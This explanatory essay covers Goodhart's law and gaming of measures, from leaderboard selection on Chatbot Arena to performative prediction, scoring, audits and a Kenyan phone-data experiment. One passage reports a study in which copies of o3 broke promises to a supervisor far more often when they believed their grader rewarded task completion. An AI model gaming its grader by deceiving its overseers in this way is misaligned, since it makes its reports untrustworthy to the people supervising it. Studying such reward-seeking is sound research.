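Sohl-Dickstein's third model also shows a difference between overfitting and gaming. It had 10,000 adjustable numbers, and it passed through all ten points while staying smooth between them. A much more powerful model can thus overfit less, but if Chloe's gaming ability doubled, the university would learn even less about her mathematics from her mark. Sohl-Dickstein thought it would be a terrible idea to fix institutions by making them better at pursuing the wrong aims.

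The disagreement is therefore mostly about words. Overfitting is an example of Goodhart's law if the law covers every case where selecting on a proxy makes it less reliable, but not if it covers only cases where rewards change people's behaviour. Goodhart's 1975 sentence is ambiguous because "pressure" could mean either selection or rewards. Neither side denies that a larger sample cures overfitting but doesn't stop people from changing their behaviour in response to rewards. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warned about relying on fixed test data.

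The choice of words can still matter in practice. A lender that thinks of gaming as a kind of overfitting will probably run the usual checks for overfitting, find that its model predicts the old borrowers well, and announce the rule with too much confidence. It is therefore better to use separate names, even if both problems belong to one broad family.

### Cases on the border

Machine learning researchers often compare models on a shared test set, and reusing it many times inflates the best score even if everybody is honest. Suppose a team tests models that would each answer 70 percent of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves each score by about 1.4 points. If these chance errors are independent, the best of ten models will score about 72 percent on average, the best of 100 nearly 74 and the best of 1,000 almost 75.

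This is overfitting by the checks above. The winner would score about 70 percent on fresh questions of the same kind, and a test with 100,000 questions would reduce the advantage of the best of 100 models to less than half a point. A reward can make the overfitting worse, since a team that needs a high score to get published has a reason to try 1,000 models where it might have tried ten, but a larger test would still fix it.

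Developers of AI systems have been able to do this deliberately. The website Chatbot Arena asks users to vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and ranks models by these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

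The best of several scores is too high on average, even if the versions tested are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so luck could easily explain the 17-point difference. A company that can keep the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from that luck.

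A company that does this is a responder, because it knows the rule and acts on it to raise its score. Publishing the luckier of two identical models is also gaming, since it raises the score without improving the model. But the company exploits only chance, so collecting more votes solves the problem. With enough votes, the two copies would have almost the same score and there would be nothing to gain from choosing between them.

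More votes would help less when the versions differ. Two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap may again be luck, but some may reflect a real difference in how much Arena users like their answers. A company that picks the version these users prefer may be choosing a better model, or just one that suits this audience better.

When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits for other tasks. They call this overfitting to the Arena, but it isn't overfitting in the narrower sense used here, because the model also does well on new questions of the same kind. It has learned what Arena users like, and the error is to treat their votes as a measure of general quality.

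The researchers couldn't measure how much any company gained, because they couldn't see the scores of other companies' private versions. Many of them disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The test with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's account of what rivals did, but two scores are too few to show how large the advantage usually is.

The Arena shows that whether anyone responds to a measure is a separate question from what kind of weakness the measure has.

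| | Nobody acts because of the rule | Somebody acts because of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **The measure is wrong by chance** | A line fitted to too few borrowers | Publishing only the best of many scores |
| **The measure is wrong in a systematic way** | Absent pupils recorded as 999 | Coaching in exam technique |

An AI model trained on a reward may or may not be a responder itself, because training can favour behaviour that scores well without the model having any idea of a reward, much as selection favoured careless laboratories. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a model acts on its idea of the rule. The researchers took copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and used invented documents to change what they believed about their grader, the automated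 process that scores their answers. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in training, the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. By the definition used here, the late model was largely a responder on this task, and the early one much less so. The evidence comes from a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, but the results suggest that a system at first merely selected by training can come to act on the rule.

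## What the designer can do about it

When people respond to a rule in ways that make its predictions wrong, the designer can collect new data and refit the rule. People then respond to the new rule, so the designer may have to repeat this many times. The alternatives are to use the measure less, predict how people will respond, hide the rule, or check the scores. Most research on these options assumes that the designer wants accurate predictions. Designers who mainly want good numbers to report, like the authorities Goodhart described, would often choose differently.

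### Fitting the rule again and again

Suppose a university predicts each pupil's natural level from their exam mark and gives larger scholarships to pupils with higher predictions. The slope of the prediction is also the weight β, because it sets how much a pupil gains from each extra mark. Natural level and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, and the university subtracts the average inflation. If pupils have responded to a weight of β, the slope that best fits their marks is 1/(1 + β²).

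The university first fits a slope to data from before anything depended on the exam, and gets 1. Pupils respond to this weight, and their new marks give a slope of 0.5. At 0.5 they game less, so the marks become more informative and the next fit gives 0.8. The following fits give 0.61, 0.73, 0.65 and 0.70, gradually approaching 0.68. When the university uses 0.68, pupils' marks give a slope of 0.68 again, so it has no reason to change the weight. This is a *fixed point*, a rule that is still the best fit to the data people produce in response to it.

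Refitting doesn't always settle. If the standard deviation of gaming ability is three times that of natural level, the best slope is 1/(1 + 9β²). The university's slope then goes from 1 to 0.10, 0.92 and 0.12, and ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. The fixed point is 0.40, but refitting never reaches it because each correction overshoots. In this model, refitting settles only if the standard deviation of gaming ability is less than twice that of natural level.

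Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the problem for many kinds of rules. They call a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts. They prove that refitting settles quickly on a fixed point if a small change in the rule causes only a small change in the data, and if the designer's error is smooth and rises steeply enough away from the best rule. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may never settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) states the standard result as a requirement that people's response be small relative to the curvature of the error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that methods with low *regret* reach stability without these conditions. Regret is how much worse the designer has done than if they had used the best single rule in hindsight.

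Even when refitting eventually settles on a rule, people are subject to the earlier rules in the meantime. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated a designer with three measures, one of them informative but very easy to game. The first rule had an average squared error of 0.27 on honest data and 3,961 once people responded. Refitting on all the data so far cut the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4. The first two rules would have been disastrous for anyone they applied to. After a thousand rounds the error was 1.96, close to the 1.94 of a rule that anticipated the response from the start. Refitting on only the latest data made the rule alternate, as in the example above. The researchers chose this case to show how standard methods can fail, so it doesn't indicate how often they do.

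A fixed point also may not be the best rule. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with partly self-fulfilling predictions, as when a bank expects a borrower to default, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. In one version of their example, half of the borrowers would repay 70 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent. The bank predicts 50 percent plus θ for the first group and 50 percent minus θ for the second, and its interest rates move repayment by a tenth of θ in the predicted direction. The fixed point is a θ of about 22 percentage points, but the bank's average squared error is lowest when θ is 25, because bolder predictions make the outcomes easier to predict. With gaming, however, the best rule is usually more cautious than the fixed point.

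### Using the measure less than the data suggest

Frankel and Kartik work out how much more cautious. Measured from the average, a pupil's mark is η + βγ. The university multiplies it by β, so its prediction is βη + β²γ and its error is β²γ − (1 − β)η. With both variances at 1 and no correlation, the average squared error, or loss, is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The term (1 − β)² comes from ignoring part of the real differences between pupils, and β⁴ comes from rewarding gaming. Gaming does so much damage at high weights because a higher β leads pupils to game more and also makes the university give more weight to the marks they inflated.

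The table divides the same loss in another way. One column gives the error that would remain if the university used the marks it receives as well as possible. The next gives the extra error from using the announced weight instead.

| Weight β | Error with the best use of the marks | Extra error from the announced weight | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
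| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

With a weight of 1, the naive university does no better than one that ignores the exam and predicts the average for everybody. The fixed point reduces the loss to 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, which reduces it to 0.29.

The university gains by using the exam less than it does at the fixed point, because pupils then game less and their marks are more useful. Moving from 0.68 to 0.66 lowers the first kind of error by about 0.014 and adds only about 0.002 of the second kind. The second kind is zero at the fixed point and grows very slowly near it, so a small step down always helps. Further down it grows faster, and below 0.59 it outweighs the benefit of more useful marks.

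In this example, noticing that pupils game at all matters far more than choosing 0.59 over 0.68. Frankel and Kartik show that that choice can matter much more if good gamers tend to have low natural levels. In an extreme case, the fixed point is almost as bad as ignoring the measure, while the best rule is almost perfect. Their advice can reverse if the designer also cares enough about gaming ability.

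A lower weight also produces a smaller rise in the average mark. The five pupils from the first example have an average gaming ability of 11, so their average mark rises by 11 points at a weight of 1 and by about 6.5 at 0.59. An education ministry that wanted to announce rising marks would prefer a weight of 1, even though it makes the predictions worse.

### Who can keep to such a rule

The best weight requires *commitment*, which means announcing a rule and keeping to it even when another would fit the resulting data better. Once pupils have responded to 0.59, the slope that best fits their marks is 0.74. If the university switches to 0.74 after the exam, its loss falls from 0.29 to 0.26. But if pupils expect the switch, they game as much as they would at 0.74, and the loss rises to 0.37. A statistician who joins the university later without knowing the reason for 0.59 would probably see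 it as a mistake and correct it.

Competing designers have an even harder time. Suppose many banks use 0.59 and one switches to 0.74. For a borrower who scores 2 points above average, the other banks predict creditworthiness of 1.18 above average, while the data justify 1.48. The bank that switched can offer this borrower a cheaper loan and still make money. For a borrower who scores 2 points below average, the other banks predict 1.18 below instead of 1.48. They charge too little and attract borrowers who are less creditworthy than they predict.

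One bank's restraint does little to reduce gaming, because borrowers respond to the market as a whole. Each bank therefore does best to follow the data, and together they end up at the fixed point. Frankel and Kartik make the same argument about colleges that use admission tests, and suggest that a government could improve on the market's result. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a proof that, under suitable conditions, several designers who refit their rules at the same time also settle on fixed points.

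### A score that hides its parts

A designer can make commitment easier by hiding the individual measures from the decision-maker. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ian Ball studies an intermediary that sees several measures, combines them into one score and shows a lender only the score. The intermediary resembles FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores.

In an invented example, creditworthiness is the sum of two unrelated qualities, each with a variance of 1. Credit utilization reflects one quality, and borrowers can game it as pupils game the exam. The length of a borrower's credit history reflects the other, and nobody can game it.

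| What the lender can do | Weight on utilization | Weight on history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both measures, can't commit | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Sees only the score | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| Sees both measures, can commit | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The score gives utilization less weight than the lender would, which discourages gaming. It gives history more weight, so that the score is still right on average. The lender would like to undo both changes but can't, because low utilization and a long history can produce the same score. Hiding information from the lender therefore improves the lender's predictions.

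Ball proves that accuracy improves with each of these steps towards commitment. The designer needs to reduce a measure's weight more if people differ more in how well they can game it. The reduction also needs to be larger if the measure is more informative, because it would otherwise carry a high weight and give people a strong reason to game it.

The method fails if the lender can also see the underlying credit report, since it can then put its own weights on the two measures. The method also needs an intermediary that wants accurate decisions, as Ball's does. An intermediary paid by borrowers might prefer a score that overstates their creditworthiness.

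### Working out the response in advance

A designer can calculate how people will respond to rules before announcing them. Hennessy and Goodhart propose a three-step procedure for doing this.

1. Choose a possible rule.
2. Change the honest data to what those people would have reported under that rule.
3. Measure how well the rule predicts outcomes from the changed data, and repeat with other rules until finding the best one.

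In the example of the three companies that could inflate large profits more easily than small ones, the lender can find the right slope before using the rule. The correct prediction was half of the true profit, and each company inflated its profit in proportion to the slope of the lender's line. With a slope of 0.4, companies would report 1.4 times their true profit, and the lender would predict 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 of the true profit, which is too high. A slope of 0.3 gives 0.39, which is too low. A slope of 0.366 gives 0.5, so every prediction is correct the first time the lender uses the rule. Refitting would reach the same slope, but only after several rounds of wrong predictions.

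The procedure can fail for a measure that counts against companies, such as debt. If the correct slope is −0.5, no slope the lender announces will produce it, because companies hide more of their debt as the penalty rises. The lender can achieve at most half the effect it wants.

When people differ in gaming ability, the procedure leads to the committed rule. The university tests each weight together with the response to that weight and arrives at 0.59. It then has to resist refitting the weight. It also needs to know how much people would game, which it can't learn from honest data. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) recommends a version of the procedure that needs no model, in which the designer imagines how people could game a measure before adopting it.

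### When it pays to have everyone game

Using a measure less isn't always the most accurate policy. Gamba and Hennessy's *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* studies a lender that sets interest rates from a score. In one version of the model, each borrower can either raise their score by a fixed amount or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the fixed amount is 10 points and the cost of adding them varies evenly between borrowers, from 0 to 4. If the slope that fits honest data is 0.38, the 10 points are worth 3.8, so 95 percent of borrowers game and the other 5 percent look worse than they are. If the lender raises the slope to 0.4, everybody games, so the lender can recover the honest figures by subtracting 10 points from every score. The line is then slightly too steep, but the lender no longer confuses honest borrowers with bad ones. If the honest slope were only 0.05,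 about an eighth of borrowers would game, and the lender would do better to flatten the line so that most of them stop.

Gamba and Hennessy find both strategies in their calculations. When borrowers can game by any amount and the cost grows with the square of the points added, they find almost no difference between the committed rule and the fixed point. But every borrower in those calculations has the same cost, so gaming destroys little information even without commitment, and there is little more that commitment could preserve.

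If the designer makes everybody game, the predictions are accurate but the borrowers are worse off. In the example, they spend an average of 2 each to end up where they started, and anyone who refuses to game on principle loses 10 points.

### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a corrected rule on real people. Lenders in Kenya use mobile phone data to decide who can borrow, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. The researchers recruited adults in Nairobi with smartphones and built an app that recorded how they used their phones. The 2020 version of the study reports 1,557 participants.

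The online appendix to the latest version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), describes the weekly tasks, which the researchers assigned at random. In some weeks participants received 50 shillings for behaving as usual, which showed their natural behaviour. In others the app paid for one habit, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening, which showed how easily people could change it. In still other weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted from their phone use that, for example, they had a high income or were intelligent.

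The researchers made these guesses with either a standard rule, which best fit natural behaviour, or a robust rule, which also allowed for how people would respond. Some participants saw only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula and could move sliders to see what different habits would earn.

Some habits were much easier to change than others. The researchers estimated that paying an ordinary participant one cent per text or call would produce about 29 extra texts in a week but only about two extra calls. Patterns such as variation in call length were harder to change than simple averages. People who considered themselves good with technology found gaming the measure easier, though most differences between people had no visible explanation.

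*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reports that disclosing the formula reduced the standard rules' performance by 17 percent on average and the robust rules' performance by 6 percent. The 2020 version reported 23 and 8 percent, so the exact figures depend on the analysis, but in both versions the robust rules lost about a third as much as the standard ones.

The appendix also gives the errors, in dollars of payment, that the researchers' model predicts for the income rules. One version of the robust rule uses costs from a survey that asked people hypothetical questions about changing their habits.

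| Rule for guessing income | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.57 | 3.88 |
| Robust, costs from the survey | 3.58 | 3.64 |
| Robust, costs from the experiment | 3.58 | 3.59 |

The robust rule loses about one cent of accuracy when the formula is secret and saves 29 cents when it isn't. The survey achieves about four fifths of that saving without paying anyone to change their habits. When the task is to guess intelligence, all three rules have almost the same error whether or not the formula is secret, so a designer can't assume the correction will always be worth the effort.

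The experiment is the best evidence that anticipating gaming works outside a simulation. Its main weakness is that participants had only a week to respond to each rule. Borrowers who need money may spend months trying to raise their scores, share tricks or install software that sends texts for them. Gaming would then be easier than the researchers estimated, and the robust rule would need new estimates.

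### Keeping the rule secret

Many companies hide their rules and refit them when the predictions get worse. Secrecy reduces gaming. In Kenya, the standard rules worked better when participants didn't know the formula, and in Colombia the jump at the cut-off appeared only after officials had learned how to calculate the score. But Björkegren and colleagues estimate that disclosing the rules lowers performance by less than 8 percent if the designer anticipates how people will respond, so secrecy is most useful to designers who haven't corrected their rules.

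When a measure is kept secret, much of the harm falls on people who follow the rules honestly. They can't find out which habits count against them or show that a decision was wrong. Manheim warns that secrecy damages trust and makes a measure seem unfair, and that the law may require openness. The European Union's data protection rules, for example, entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

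Secrecy can also make a measure less accurate if the secret leaks to a few people, because the university can't correct for gaming when it doesn't know who is doing it. Pupils with expensive tutors or well-connected parents are the most likely to hear of a trick. Secrecy also helps a designer who wants flattering results, since outsiders can't tell whether the formula changed because it predicted badly or because the results looked bad.

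### Leaving part of the decision to chance

A designer can instead publish the rule but make some of it random. Frankel and Kartik cite a 2018 paper by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on how random rewards can reduce gaming and improve effort when people have several tasks.

In the example where students could study, cheat on the test or look up homework answers, suppose the teacher announces that a coin toss will decide whether the test or the homework counts. On average, an hour of each activity then adds as much to the grade as it did when both scores counted equally. Studying is again the best choice, but the teacher has to mark only one task. Students who dislike risk have an extra reason to study, because it raises the grade whichever way the coin falls. As before, this fails if cheating on both tasks takes less time than studying.

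Random admission can also remove the reason to game a cut-off. In the earlier example, a place was worth 2, each extra mark took effort equivalent to 0.25, and Dev raised his 65 marks to the required 70. Suppose the university draws lots, with the chance of admission rising steadily from zero at 60 marks to certainty at 80. An extra mark then adds 5 percentage points to the chance, which is worth only 0.1, so nobody games. Marks then reflect what pupils know, but Dev has a 25 percent chance of a place and Ella, who knows more, has only 50 percent. In 2019 Braverman and Garg argued that chance can sometimes make accept-or-reject decisions more accurate as well as reduce the effort spent on gaming. But Ball proves that adding chance to a linear score never improves on the best score without it, so chance isn't a general remedy.

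Compared with the original cut-off of 70, this lottery most harms pupils whose honest mark is 70 or just above, because their sure place becomes a roughly even chance. Pupils with 80 or more lose nothing. A lottery can also help people who would otherwise have to game to defend a place. With the cut-off raised to 77, Ella had to game to keep her place, which left her a net gain of only 0.25. Under the lottery, she gains 1 on average without gaming. Björkegren and colleagues object that randomising a rule defeats much of the purpose of publishing it, which is to let people know how they will be judged.

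### Checking the scores

Audits raise the cost of gaming instead of reducing its reward. If they double that cost for everybody, the university's loss at the fixed point falls from 0.32 to 0.15. This is a much larger improvement than commitment gives, and the university doesn't have to ignore its own data. The 0.15 doesn't include the cost of the audits. Audits can also detect false records more easily than coaching in exam technique, which breaks no rules.

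People can also learn from inspections how to avoid them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Chilean fish sellers, where stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could lead sellers to work out how inspections worked and evade them more effectively.

The accuracy of an audit depends heavily on who employs the auditor. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing the customer. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

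For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

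The fund that paid the auditors bore the costs, along with factories that could no longer buy a good report, while people living nearby got cleaner air and water. Reported pollution rose under the new audit system although actual pollution fell, so a regulator who only wanted good numbers would have kept the old system.
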